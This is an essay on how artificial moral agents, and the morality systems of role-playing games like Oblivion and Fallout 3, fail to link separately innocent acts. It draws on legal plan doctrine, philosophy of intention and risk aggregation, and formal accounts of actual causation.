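# Linking Separately Innocent Acts When Judging an Artificial Agent's Moral Responsibility

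## What does a machine miss when it judges each act on its own?

Artificial morality is a research field that aims to make computer systems able to take moral considerations into account. Researchers call such a system an artificial moral agent. It has to judge acts, whether its own or someone else's, and the simplest way is to judge them one at a time, giving each a value based on what the agent has just done and whom it affected. This method fails when an agent reaches a bad end through steps that each look harmless. To catch such an agent, a system must link the steps by working out how one act made another possible, effective or excusable.

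Computer role-playing games provide small, clear examples of the failure. Many have a morality system, the part of the program that identifies morally relevant acts and assigns them a moral value. In *From Games to Moral Agents*, Joan Casas-Roma and Joan Arnedo-Moreno (2019) examined several of these systems to learn what an artificial moral agent would need. Games are useful for this because the game engine, which runs the virtual world, has nearly perfect information about that world and everyone in it. They argue that a problem that arises even under those conditions will probably arise in the real world too, where information is incomplete and sometimes wrong.

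### The spell case

The fantasy video game The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion (2006) penalises players for killing a peaceful computer-controlled villager, but not for killing one who attacked first, because the program treats that as self-defence. Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno describe how players exploit this by casting a spell that enrages a villager, who then attacks everyone in sight and can be killed without penalty.

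UESPWiki, a player-maintained reference site for the series, explains the rules in more detail. A bounty is a price on the player's head for a witnessed crime, and infamy is the game's running count of bad deeds.

| What the player does | How Oblivion classifies it |
|---|---|
| Starts a fight with a villager, or uses a hostile spell on one | Assault, with a bounty of 40 gold |
| Has a summoned or commanded ally attack a villager | Assault |
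| Casts a Frenzy spell on a villager | No crime |
| Kills a character who is not hostile | Murder, with a bounty of 1,000 gold and one point of infamy |
| Fights back in self-defence | No crime |
| Causes a death by poison, drowning or a fall | Not murder |

The player has to pass two checks. The check for assault depends on the type of spell. UESPWiki's *Frenzy* page lists this one as "Offensive (Non-hostile)", so casting it does not count as an assault. The spell raises the target's Aggression, a number that represents how inclined they are to attack. The check for murder depends on whether the victim was hostile when killed. By then the villager is hostile, so the player passes this check too.

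A little notation shows where the fault lies. Let *s* be the state of the world when someone performs an act *a*, and let *v*(*a*, *s*) be the value that the morality system assigns to the act. A system that judges each act alone adds up the separate values:

*v*(cast the spell, villager peaceful) + *v*(kill, villager hostile) = 0 + 0 = 0

If the player had killed the villager with a sword instead, the sum would have included *v*(kill, villager peaceful), which carries the full penalty for murder. The villager became hostile only because of the player's own spell. But the state that the program checks at the moment of the killing records only that the villager is hostile, not why.

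Players can make the chain longer. UHS's *Frenzy Tips*, part of a hint guide to the game, recommends using the game's persuasion feature to lower the villager's opinion of the player, preferably below 10 points, before casting the spell. The history (the ordered record of acts and events) then consists of an unpleasant conversation, a spell, a brawl and a death, and the game records none of these steps as a crime.

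Oblivion does link some acts. When a summoned creature attacks a villager, the program charges the player with assault. The designers wrote that link in by hand for one kind of intermediary, and wrote none for the enraged villager or the poisoned apple. Morrowind, the preceding game in the series, has the same exemption for Frenzy, and UESPWiki recommends the spell there for killing someone in front of people who would witness an assault. In Skyrim, the next game, players reported on UESPWiki's *Skyrim talk:Frenzy (effect)* (2012) that the spell does count as assault on most peaceful targets, unless the caster is hidden. If they are right, Skyrim penalizes casting the spell, but that does not by itself connect the spell to a killing that follows it, and the penalty for assault in Oblivion was a twenty-fifth of the penalty for murder.

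### The luring case

Fallout 3 (2008) is set in the ruins left by a nuclear war. In one quest, the human residents of a fortified tower refuse to admit a band of ghouls, people mutated by radiation. The player can side with the residents and kill the ghouls.

The game scores the player's moral standing as karma. The score runs from −1000 to 1000, according to UHS, whose hint guides cover the game. Killing evil characters can raise karma, and killing good or neutral ones lowers it. Killing the ghouls' leader appears to lower it significantly, because a player-made modification on Nexus Mods changes his alignment (a label such as good or evil) to neutral so that killing him "doesn't impose a significant karma penalty", according to its notes.

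Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno report that the player can avoid the loss by luring hostile creatures into the ghouls' den. The creatures kill the ghouls, and the player's karma doesn't change. The morality system in effect checks whether the player did the killing and, if so, what alignment the victim had. Because the player didn't kill the ghouls, the system never checks their alignment, and it treats leading the creatures into the den as ordinary walking.

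The way the game stores karma makes the problem harder to repair afterwards. A companion study, *Categorizing Morality Systems Through the Lens of Fallout* (Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno, 2019), compared five games of the series and found that Fallout 3 pools good and evil deeds in one running total. Individual deeds cannot be recovered from that total, and enough small kindnesses will cancel any atrocity. The first two games also gave the player lasting labels for particular deeds, such as "Childkiller", but Fallout 3 dropped them. Those labels would not have helped much here, since a label needs a recognised deed to trigger it. The game misses the luring even though karma changes at once whether or not anyone sees an act, so more witnesses would not have helped either.

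### Where the two cases differ

Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno treat the two tricks as related symptoms of the same inability to link events. But the cases are built differently, and a fix for one would not necessarily fix the other.

In the luring case, the earlier act leads to the harm. The player lures in creatures that kill the ghouls, which would otherwise have lived. The morality system misidentifies who caused the deaths. A program that traced the causes of each death back a few steps would reach the player.

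In the spell case, the player kills the villager directly, and the program registers this. The earlier act, casting the spell, leads to the justification, the condition that makes an otherwise wrong act permissible. Without the spell, the player could still have killed the villager, but the killing would have been murder. A program that looked only for the causes of the death would therefore identify the player, classify the killing as self-defence and stop. It would also have to check how the player came to be under attack.

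One variant combines the luring case and the spell case. Guards in Oblivion will not attack the player or other characters even when enraged. According to UESPWiki, a player can bypass this restriction by enraging a guard and then summoning a skeleton that faces the other way. The guard attacks the skeleton, and the program marks the guard as an aggressor. Other guards and townspeople then attack that guard, much as in the luring case. The player may also join in and kill the guard without committing a crime, as in the spell case.

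### A model of a moral act and its gaps

Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno divide the work of an artificial moral agent into three tasks. The agent must *identify* which events are morally relevant, *assess* how good or bad each one is, and *react* by choosing an act that aims at the most desirable outcome. They observe that existing designs concentrate on assessing and reacting, because researchers give the system situations that a person has already marked as moral. Oblivion never identifies the spell as a moral event, and Fallout 3 never identifies the luring as one, so neither game goes on to assess it.

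To help with identification they propose a general model of a moral act, which they distilled from Oblivion, Fallout 3 and the older game Ultima IV. It has these parts:

- an agent, with an alignment or, in a richer version, a record of its past moral acts;
- the act, with a set of possible consequences, each of which has some probability;
- a patient, meaning whoever or whatever receives the consequences, again with an alignment or a record;
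- the relationship between agent and patient, which may explain the choice, as when one of the people on the track in a trolley dilemma is a relative of the person at the lever;
- the effects of the act on the agent, which matter when, for example, the thief who takes food from a market is a starving child.

The relationship and the effects on the agent are additions, used to assess an act after the system has identified it. The model contains no values, so a designer has to supply a view of what is good and bad before the model can produce a verdict. Two designers with different views may get different verdicts on the same event.

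The model would do better than Fallout 3 on the luring case. The ghouls' death is a probable consequence of leading monsters into their den, so a system that looked far enough ahead could include it in the description of the luring and name the ghouls as patients. In the spell case, describing any single act is not enough. The villager's rage is a probable consequence of the spell, but the villager's death depends on what the player chooses to do next. A description of the killing has no place for what the player did a minute before. The agent's record does not supply this information, because the model uses it to represent the agent's character. The record also holds only acts that the system has already recognised as moral, and the trick relies on acts that the system does not recognise.

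Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno acknowledge that neither the games nor their own model can yet do what is needed. A proper system would have to track chains of cause and effect between acts that seem independent, to identify how one act created the conditions for another. It would also have to determine how the results of one act affect the moral weight of a later one. They add that separate events, taken together, may reveal a goal that none of them shows alone.

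The consequences and moral patients in the model would also have to correspond to something in the agent's own representation of its environment. This is fairly easy in a game, because the engine creates every villager and already stores whether that villager is alive, hostile or evil. A hospital robot has no such record, so its designers would have to decide which entities count as moral patients, whether the same consequence matters equally to all of them, and how the robot should recognise both patients and consequences. The 2019 paper states these requirements but leaves how to meet them to later work.

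### A good intention with a bad outcome

A morality system should not hold an agent responsible for everything that follows from its acts, as the settlement case from the same quest in Fallout 3 shows. Instead of killing the ghouls or helping them break in, the player can negotiate an agreement for humans and ghouls to share the tower. A few days later the two groups seem to get along. After a few more days the humans have gone, and the player can find their bodies in the basement. The ghouls' leader explains that there was a "disagreement".

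The player earns good karma for the negotiation and keeps it after the massacre. Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno defend this result by arguing that the intention was good and the massacre was unforeseeable. They treat karma as a measure of intention, which they infer from the consequences that were most likely given what the agent believed.

The verdict seems right, but it is weak evidence that the game measures intentions. *Towards Simulated Morality Systems* (Casas-Roma, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) takes that description of karma from a fan-written wiki, and The Vault, a Fallout fan wiki, has much the same statement. A simpler explanation fits equally well, which is that the game awards karma when the player concludes the agreement and never returns to the matter. If so, a player who brokered the peace hoping for a massacre would get the same reward, and the honest negotiator would escape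 blame because of the same limitation that lets the luring go unpunished.

The negotiator's responsibility also depends on how much they could have foreseen, which small details of the story can change. The modification on Nexus Mods adds warnings about the ghoul leader's intentions after the peaceful solution and splits the slaughter into two stages, giving the player more time to prevent it. The negotiation is the same act in both versions, but a player who received the warnings and did nothing would be more responsible for the slaughter.

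### Kinds of responsibility

These cases involve three distinct ideas that people confuse in everyday speech. An agent has *causal responsibility* for an outcome if its act in fact helped bring that outcome about. *Blameworthiness* comes in degrees and depends on what the agent believed, or should have believed, when it acted. *Moral responsibility* is broader. An agent bears it when praise or blame for what it did is appropriate, which requires the agent to be the kind of thing that one can sensibly praise or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that moral responsibility overlaps with the other two ideas, and with accountability and liability, and that philosophers disagree about whether it requires free will and whether only humans can have it.

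The honest negotiator has some causal responsibility for the massacre, since the ghouls entered the tower under the agreement, but deserves little or no blame. The enraged villager attacks people, but the spell removes the blame. The monsters in the ghouls' den cause the deaths most directly, but if they are beasts, they are not morally responsible for anything. The player who lured them is causally responsible and also blameworthy, having wanted the ghouls dead. A morality system that stored one number for "responsibility" could not represent these differences.

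People have long disputed whether a machine can be morally responsible. Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argued that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They count a system as an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it changes state. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to describe it by. They then treat morality as a threshold on those features, so that an agent is good if all its acts respect the threshold and evil if any act violates it. On this view, people can hold a machine accountable as a source of good or evil without claiming that it deserves blame.

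The game cases expose a weakness in the threshold. If the observed features describe only the present act, an agent that performs the spell trick satisfies the threshold at every step and is judged good. The definition can avoid this result only if the observer includes facts about earlier acts among the features.

In *Computer systems*, Deborah Johnson (2006) denies that computers are moral agents. She starts from a standard account of action with five conditions: an agent with internal mental states, including an intending to act; an outward event, such as a bodily movement; a causal link from the internal state to that event; an outward effect; and a patient whom the effect can help or harm. She argues that computers plausibly satisfy the last four. A signal from a computer can switch off a life-support machine, for instance. But computers have no mental states, and even if someone described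 them as having such states, they would lack intendings to act that arise from freedom. Johnson still considers computers part of morality, because people design and use them with purposes. She would therefore evaluate the designer, the artefact and the user together.

Others have continued the argument from both sides. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, raised the question of whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Carissa Véliz (2021) compared algorithms to the zombies in philosophical thought experiments, which behave exactly like people but feel nothing. She concluded that an algorithm cannot be a moral agent because it lacks the understanding that comes with feeling. The question was still open in 2026, when Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri took up Floridi's view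 again in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*.

Linking acts matters on both sides of this dispute. For Floridi and Sanders, an observer needs the linked history to judge the machine. For Johnson, that history should extend to the people who built or deployed the machine, because they are responsible.

The machine may also be the actor as well as the judge. In the spell and luring cases, it judges a human player. In other cases in Oblivion, software controls both the offender and those who punish it. According to Casas-Roma and colleagues, a hungry character with a low score for respecting the law may steal food from a market stall without a script telling it to, and computer-controlled guards will kill the thief if it cannot pay the fine. Casas-Roma and Arnedo-Moreno point out that an artificial moral agent at work in the world would hold both roles at once, since it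 would oversee acts that it may itself have performed. A flaw in how it judges acts would then also be a flaw in how it chooses them. If it cannot detect anything wrong with the spell trick when a player uses it, it has no reason to avoid the trick in its own plans.

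## Can acts that are each permissible add up to a wrong?

A player who enrages a villager in order to kill them is carrying out a plan. One way to link the steps is to judge the plan first and let that judgment determine whether each step is wrong. American judges developed this idea, which can be called the plan view, in the early twentieth century, mostly in business cases.

### Holmes on plots and their parts

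In *Aikens v. Wisconsin* (1904), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an agreement among the managers of three Milwaukee newspapers. After a rival, the Journal Company, raised its advertising rates by about 25%, the managers agreed to charge a matching increase to any advertiser who paid the Journal's new rate. Advertisers who refused to pay it could keep advertising in the three papers at the old rate. Wisconsin prosecuted the managers under a statute against combining to injure someone's business "wilfully or maliciously". They replied that they had agreed only to decline certain contracts, which anyone has a right to do.

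Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Court, rejected the argument. He wrote that the character of a bodily movement depends on the consequences that will follow it in the circumstances, and that forming a plot is already an act. Even conduct that the Constitution protects can be a step in a criminal plot, and the plot can be punished even though the step is innocent. Holmes allowed the state to punish the plot, but he did not hold that each refusal to sell advertising space had become a crime.

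Holmes went further in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Swift and Company v. United States* (1905). The government accused meat packers who together controlled about six-tenths of the interstate trade in fresh meat of trying to monopolise it. It alleged that they agreed not to bid against each other for cattle, bid prices up for a few days at a time to draw in shipments, fixed their selling prices, and kept a blacklist of dealers. The packers objected that the separate acts were lawful and that intent could make no difference. Holmes answered that the acts belonged to a single scheme, and that "The plan may make the parts unlawful."

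Holmes reasoned that some acts need only natural processes to produce a harm, while others produce it only if someone does something more. When further acts are needed, he argued, the intent to perform them creates a dangerous probability that the harm will occur, and a statute may target that probability before the harm occurs.

The trial court's injunction shows how much depended on purpose. It barred the packers from jointly cutting shipments to a market unless they were trying in good faith to stop perishable meat from piling up. It likewise barred shared credit rules unless they were meant solely as protection against dishonest dealers. The U.S. Supreme Court found a ban on "any other method or device" for restraining trade too broad, because the packers needed to know what the order forbade. Holmes also conceded that the scheme was so large that nobody could tie the main offence to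 a particular time and place. A system that scores acts one at a time has the same difficulty, because it cannot record a wrong that isn't tied to a particular act.

Both cases involved several people acting together, whereas the spell case has a single planner. *Badders v. United States* (1916) also had a single planner. A man had posted letters to carry out a fraud he had devised, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction on seven counts, one for each of seven letters. Holmes, citing his two earlier opinions, wrote that intent can make an otherwise innocent act, such as posting a letter, criminal if it is a step in a plot.

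These rulings concern what governments may punish, so they are limited evidence for a moral view. In *Aikens* the Court also took the managers' malice as given, because they had not properly denied it, and read "maliciously" to mean doing harm for its own sake. Holmes noted that "wilfully", read literally, would cover people who formed a new partnership to take customers from a rival. A plan view that condemned every plan aimed at someone else's loss would therefore condemn ordinary competition. The plan must be wrong on independent grounds before it can make its parts wrong.

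### Splitting a cash deposit

Financial law provides a closer parallel to a program that scores each act alone. American banks must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A person with $100,000 in cash can avoid every report by dividing it into eleven transactions, each below the limit, which lawyers call structuring. A clerk who checks each transaction against the threshold will find nothing to report, so in 1986 Congress made it an offence to break up a transaction to evade the report.

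The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) dealt with what a person who splits up transactions to avoid a reporting requirement has to know to be guilty. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack at a casino in Reno, Nevada, and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report a cash payment of that size, but not a cashier's cheque. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. When he learned that banks also had to file reports, he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, each from a different bank.

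Ratzlaf admitted that he knew of the banks' duty to report and meant to avoid it. The trial judge told the jury that this was enough, and the jury convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The penalty applied to people who violated the law "willfully", and the majority read this to require that Ratzlaf also knew structuring was illegal.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, gave examples of structuring by people with no crime to hide. A small-business owner might deposit $9,500 twice a week, instead of a larger sum once a week, to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars, or might want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Ginsburg also recalled an example from the nineteenth century, when cheques of $20 or more carried a two-cent tax. A careful person who owed $20 could legally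 avoid the tax by writing two $10 cheques.

Congress disagreed with the Court in *Ratzlaf*. It amended the law to remove the requirement of wilfulness for offences completed after 23 September 1994, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived part of its manual for prosecutors. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted to evade the report. The business owner who is avoiding an audit is therefore at risk of prosecution. The government's lawyers had already accepted in *Ratzlaf* that she would be at risk under their reading of the earlier law.

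The purpose still matters, because the deposits alone do not show whether the depositor did anything wrong. A shop that takes in $9,500 every few days and banks the money as it arrives has the same deposit record as the owner in Ginsburg's example. A program that totalled deposits over a week would flag both. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds in September 2026. A higher threshold would not help distinguish the two cases, because it would only change how large each deposit could be without being reported.

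In both structuring and the spell trick, the agent arranges the steps to get past the check. The government never claimed that Ratzlaf's cash came from crime, and the only harm it had to prove was the attempt to keep the report from being filed. But the spell trick ends in a death, which would be bad even if the game had no morality system to get around.

### How a plan ties acts together

Philosophers of action have tried to explain why a series of movements can count as one act. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe described a man pumping water into the cistern of a house from a source he knows someone has poisoned. He is moving his arm up and down, operating the pump, filling the cistern and poisoning the household. On Anscombe's account, these are four true descriptions of one act, each taking in more of the circumstances than the last.

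The descriptions form an order, which a questioner can reveal by repeatedly asking "Why?". The man moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill the cistern, and fills the cistern to poison the people who drink from it. Not every true description belongs in this series. The pump may click, for example, but he isn't pumping to make it click. A man who didn't know about the poison would still be poisoning the household, but not intentionally.

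This explains what goes wrong when a program records an act under its narrowest description. Oblivion correctly records that the player cast a spell on a villager. But it has no way to record that a player who has the trick in mind is also getting the villager to attack so that they can kill without penalty.

But the spell differs from the pump because the player who has cast it still has to kill the villager, and may yet change their mind. Once the man has filled the cistern, the poison reaches the household without any further decision on his part. Casting the spell can't accurately be described as "killing the villager" at the moment it happens, though it may be "preparing to kill the villager". Holmes drew the same distinction between harms that follow by natural forces and harms that need further acts.

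Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) helps to close the gap. Bratman argued that an intention is a commitment, not just a wish combined with a belief about how to satisfy it. The commitment is usually part of a larger plan that the agent has only partly filled in. Once committed, the agent does not reconsider without a reason. The agent must also find means to the end and rule out options that would not fit with the rest of the plan.

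A player who has decided to kill the villager needs an excuse and looks for one, and the spell provides it. The same player will not warn the villager or lead them away from the fight, because either would defeat the plan. A player who casts the spell just to see what happens has made no such commitment and may do either. On Bratman's account, the casting and the killing are linked because one decision organises both. A program would need a definition of intention before it could use this idea, and choosing that definition is a separate problem.

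### Whether a bad intention makes an act wrong

Anscombe and Bratman explain how acts can belong together, but that doesn't imply that a bad plan makes a permissible act impermissible. Several philosophers have denied that it does.

In a well-known example from Judith Jarvis Thomson's article *Self-Defense* (1991), a pilot in a just war has orders to bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital and asks whether dropping the bombs is permissible. Thomson argued that it would be odd to reply that this depends on the pilot's intentions, so that the bombing is permissible if the pilot means to destroy the factory and impermissible if the pilot means to kill the children. The pilot needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and cannot learn about them by examining their own motives.

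In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon distinguished whether an act is permissible from what it shows about the person who does it. Principles about permissibility guide someone deciding what to do by directing attention to the reasons for and against each option. A critic looking back at the decision can also ask whether the agent responded well to those reasons. A person may thus do something permissible for a terrible reason and deserve criticism for that reason. Scanlon suggested that people confuse the two questions because they use the same principles to answer both.

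Suppose two negotiators in the settlement case have the same evidence, all of it suggesting that peace will hold. One wants peace, while the other brokers the agreement hoping it will lead to a massacre. Both say and do the same things. On the plan view, the second negotiator's act is wrong because it is a step towards a massacre. Thomson and Scanlon hold that both negotiators act permissibly, though the second is a much worse person. Their position has an advantage here, because a bystander whom the second negotiator asked whether to go ahead would have every reason to say yes, given that the agreement was the best hope for both groups.

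Scanlon did allow intention an indirect role. What someone intends is a sign of what they will do next, so it can change the likely effects of letting them begin, and those effects bear on permissibility.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a player who casts the spell as a prank goes on to kill the villager 10% of the time, and a player who has planned the killing does so 90% of the time. If *D* is the badness of the death, the expected harm from it is 0.1*D* for the prank and 0.9*D* for the plan. A rule that tolerated an expected harm of up to 0.2*D* would allow the prank casting and block the planned one, though the two look identical. The calculation uses a bad intention only as evidence that harm is likely, and doesn't treat it as wrong in itself.

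This restores much of the plan view, because the early, harmless-looking step counts as wrong before anyone has been hurt, and other people have a reason to intervene. Holmes reasoned very similarly in *Swift*, where intent mattered because it made the further acts dangerously probable. Thomson and Scanlon could therefore accept most of the legal doctrine's results, so the doctrine supports the plan view less than its most quoted sentence suggests.

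The concession does not apply to the second negotiator, whose hopes have no effect on what the two groups later do. It also fits badly with the planner's own point of view. Someone deciding whether to cast the spell can't treat the killing as a forecast, as an onlooker would, because they can decide not to kill. The same applies to an artificial agent that judges its own plans. If it predicts that it will kill the villager, the sensible response is to drop the killing from the plan.

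The remaining gap is at the end of the sequence. When the player strikes the fatal blow, which is the act Oblivion excuses, no later step is left to predict, so the player's intention is no longer useful as evidence. Someone who shares Thomson's and Scanlon's view must find the wrong in the situation itself, above all in the fact that the player created the danger that now serves as the excuse. How far a self-made danger weakens a claim of self-defence is a separate question, but answering it does not require knowing what the player intended.

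Both sides can therefore condemn the spell trick, but they need different information to do so. On the plan view, a morality system must establish that the player cast the spell in order to kill. On Thomson's and Scanlon's view, it must establish who enraged the villager, and it needs the player's intention only to predict what will happen next or to decide how much blame is due. A game can store who enraged the villager much more easily than the player's intention, because its engine processed the spell.

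The views differ on a player who enrages the villager as a prank, is attacked, and kills the villager in the struggle. The player did not plan to kill, so the plan view gives no reason to treat the casting as part of a killing. A system that relied only on plans would therefore miss this player's responsibility for the danger. Relying only on the history would not solve the problem, because this player's history is the same as that of someone who planned the killing, and the system could not distinguish them.

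### Sums without a hidden goal

Acts can also add up to a problem when the agent has no bad purpose. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith described such a case in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). They challenged moral theories that forbid killing an innocent person no matter how many lives it would save. They asked what someone should do under such a theory when unsure whether a person is innocent.

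A skier is heading down a slope and will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. The only way to stop the skier is to shoot. Under the theory, shooting is permissible if the skier means to kill the ten, but not if the skier is unaware of the danger. We can rarely be certain that someone is guilty, so a defender of the theory might permit the shot when the probability of guilt passes some threshold.

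Let the threshold be 95%. Now suppose that there are two skiers on separate slopes, each threatening a different group of ten, and that each is 96% likely to be guilty. Taken alone, each shot passes. If the two skiers' guilt is independent, however, the probability that both are guilty is

0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216

or about 92%, which is below the threshold. Each shooting is permissible, and shooting both is not. This breaks a principle that many people find obvious, that if it is permissible to do one thing and permissible to do another whatever happens with the first, then it is permissible to do both. Philosophers call the step from separate verdicts to a joint verdict agglomeration.

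The shortfall grows with the number of skiers, as long as each is 96% likely to be guilty and the cases are independent.

| Skiers shot | Chance that all are guilty | Expected number of innocent people killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.08 |
| 5 | 82% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 66% | 0.40 |
| 17 | 50% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 2% | 4.00 |

Independence matters less than one might expect. If the skiers were working together, so that they were either both guilty or both innocent, the joint probability would be 96% and the problem would disappear. But for it to reach 95%, one skier's guilt would have to make the other's about 99% likely. At the other extreme, if at most one of them could be innocent, the joint probability would be 92%, barely lower than in the independent case.

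Applying the threshold to everything the agent does, the obvious repair, has strange results. After shooting the first skier, the agent would have to let the second group of ten die, even though the evidence against the second skier is just as strong. A different person on the second slope would be allowed to shoot, so the fate of the ten would depend on how many shots the person there had already fired elsewhere.

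Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch offered another solution in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty* (2008). They argued that constraints against killing are individualistic, meaning they protect people one by one. Each skier can demand that nobody shoots *them* without strong enough evidence of *their* guilt, and the agent meets that demand for both. The 92% figure applies to the pair, and there is no third person whom the agent could wrong by falling short of 95%. On this reasoning, shooting both is permissible and agglomeration still holds.

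The reply fits how people treat other decisions under a standard of proof. A court that convicts a hundred defendants, each on strong evidence, has probably convicted someone innocent, but nobody would acquit the hundredth for that reason. The last row of the table shows the reply's drawback. An agent that follows the rule a hundred times should expect to kill four innocent people, which can't be seen by looking at any single decision. Someone who thinks the total matters could accept every individual shot and still want a threshold stricter than 95% wherever the rule will be used often.

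Individualism also allows risks to be added together when the same person bears all of them. Suppose an agent exposes one patient to ten independent risks of death, each of 1%, under a rule that permits no more than 5%. Each exposure complies with the rule, but the patient's total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and the patient can complain about that total. A morality system built on Aboodi, Borer and Enoch's reasoning would therefore have to keep a running total of risk for each patient, even when the acts have no common purpose and none made another possible.

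## Which earlier acts led to the harm?

To decide whether a player really killed a villager in self-defence, a program has to find out why the villager was attacking. It has to pick out the earlier acts that led to the attack from many that had nothing to do with it. This is the problem of actual causation. An actual cause is an event that helped to bring about a particular outcome, rather than a kind of event that tends to do so. Speeding tends to cause accidents, for example, but whether it caused one driver's accident depends on what happened on that road.

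One method is to start from the outcome and walk backwards. Batusov and Soutchanski (2018) gave this method a precise form in *Situation Calculus Semantics for Actual Causality*. The situation calculus is a logical language for describing how acts change the world. A description in it contains:

- acts, such as driving from one place to another;
- a precondition for each act, which is what must be true of the world for the act to be possible;
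- facts that can change, called fluents, such as where a car is;
- a rule for each fluent, listing the acts that make it true and the acts that make it false.

A fluent stays the same unless an act changes it. A "situation" in this language is the whole sequence of acts since the start, so two different sequences are different situations even if they leave the world in the same condition. Oblivion, however, checks for murder using only the villager's present condition.

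Because the rules state exactly what changes each fluent, a program can also apply them in reverse. In this step, which logicians call regression, the program takes a fact that holds after an act and works out what must have held before the act.

### Walking back from an outcome

Khan and Soutchanski (2019), in *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, illustrate the method with a driverless car that has a system for avoiding collisions when it turns. A hacker can corrupt this system at any time, and any turn the car makes after that damages it. The car has to be at an intersection to turn there or to drive on from it. Five things happen:

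1. The car drives from intersection I to intersection J.
2. The car turns at J.
3. A hacker corrupts the system.
4. The car drives from J to K.
5. The car turns at K, which damages it.

The program first looks for the act that changed the outcome from false to true, after which it stayed true. It then works out what had to be true just before that act for the act to have this effect, and adds the act's precondition. The program treats this combined condition as the new outcome to explain and repeats the search in the part of the history before that act.

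| Condition to explain | Act that made it true | What had to hold just before |
|---|---|---|
| The car is damaged | Turning at K | The car is at K, and its system is corrupted or it is already damaged |
| The car is at K, and its system is corrupted or it is already damaged | Driving from J to K | The car is at J, and its system is corrupted or it is already damaged |
| The car is at J, and its system is corrupted or it is already damaged | Hacking the system | The car is at J |
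| The car is at J | Driving from I to J | The car is at I |

The car was at I from the start, so no act explains that condition and the search ends. The search always ends because the history is finite. The four acts it found form an achievement causal chain, which consists of the acts in a history that brought about an outcome and the earlier acts that made those acts possible or effective.

The turn at J is missing from the chain because it happened before the hack and contributed nothing to the outcome. If the hacker had hacked the system twice in a row, the chain would include only the first hack, since the second would have changed nothing. The drive from I to J, though harmless in itself, is in the chain because the car could not otherwise have reached K. An act therefore belongs in the chain if it contributed to the outcome, whether or not it was blameworthy. An observer who didn't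 know whether the system was already corrupted at the start could not be sure which acts belonged in the chain.

### Tracing the spell case twice

Suppose a program describes the spell case as three acts: the player casts the spell, the villager attacks, and the player kills the villager. The villager attacks only when enraged. The player can kill any living villager, peaceful or not.

If the search starts from the outcome "the villager is dead", it first finds the killing, which made this true. The killing would have had the same result whatever mood the villager was in. Its only precondition, that the villager was alive, had been true from the start, so the search ends after one step and the chain contains only the killing. This is correct, since the player could have killed the villager without casting any spell.

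We can also start from "the villager was killed while attacking". The killing also made this true, but only because the villager was attacking at the time. The villager's attack made that condition true, and the attack required the villager to be enraged. The spell enraged the villager. The chain now contains the spell, the attack and the killing.

The history and the method are the same both times, and only the outcome to explain is different. To judge the killing, a program must therefore trace the causes of the justification as well as the harm. The value *v*(kill, *s*) that Oblivion gives to a killing depends on whether the villager is hostile in the state *s*, so the program should trace what caused the hostility. It should also trace the causes of any other fact that changes the value of an act. This gives designers a manageable list of things to trace, but the list will be incomplete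 if their account of what can justify an act is incomplete.

The result also depends on how the designer writes the preconditions. Some players insult the villager before casting the spell, as a hint guide advises. The program includes the insult in the chain if the designer has made dislike of the player a precondition of the attack, but leaves it out if the insult only makes an attack more likely.

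The luring case needs only one search, which starts from "the ghouls are dead". The creatures' attack made this true. The attack required the creatures to be in the den, and the player had led them there, so the chain contains both the luring and the attack.

In the settlement case, the negotiation is also part of the causal chain, because it let the ghouls into the tower. Tracing causes does not distinguish the honest negotiator from the player who lured the creatures.

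### What would have happened otherwise

The backward search does not consider what would have happened if someone had acted differently, which is the basis of the best-known definition of actual cause, developed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) set out this definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe the world with variables and with equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others.

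The obvious test is whether the outcome would have failed to occur but for the event. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and a simple example defeats it. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle. Billy was ready to throw his own rock if she did not. Without Suzy's throw the bottle would have shattered anyway, yet she clearly shattered it. The Halpern-Pearl definition deals with this by requiring three conditions for an event to be an actual cause of an outcome:

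1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the event, the outcome does not happen.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing" is not a cause.

Billy did not throw. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) discusses a version in which both children throw and Suzy's rock gets there first. Here we hold fixed that Billy's rock missed the bottle. We may not hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, because it hit. The second condition lets us hold fixed only what actually happened, not anything we can imagine.

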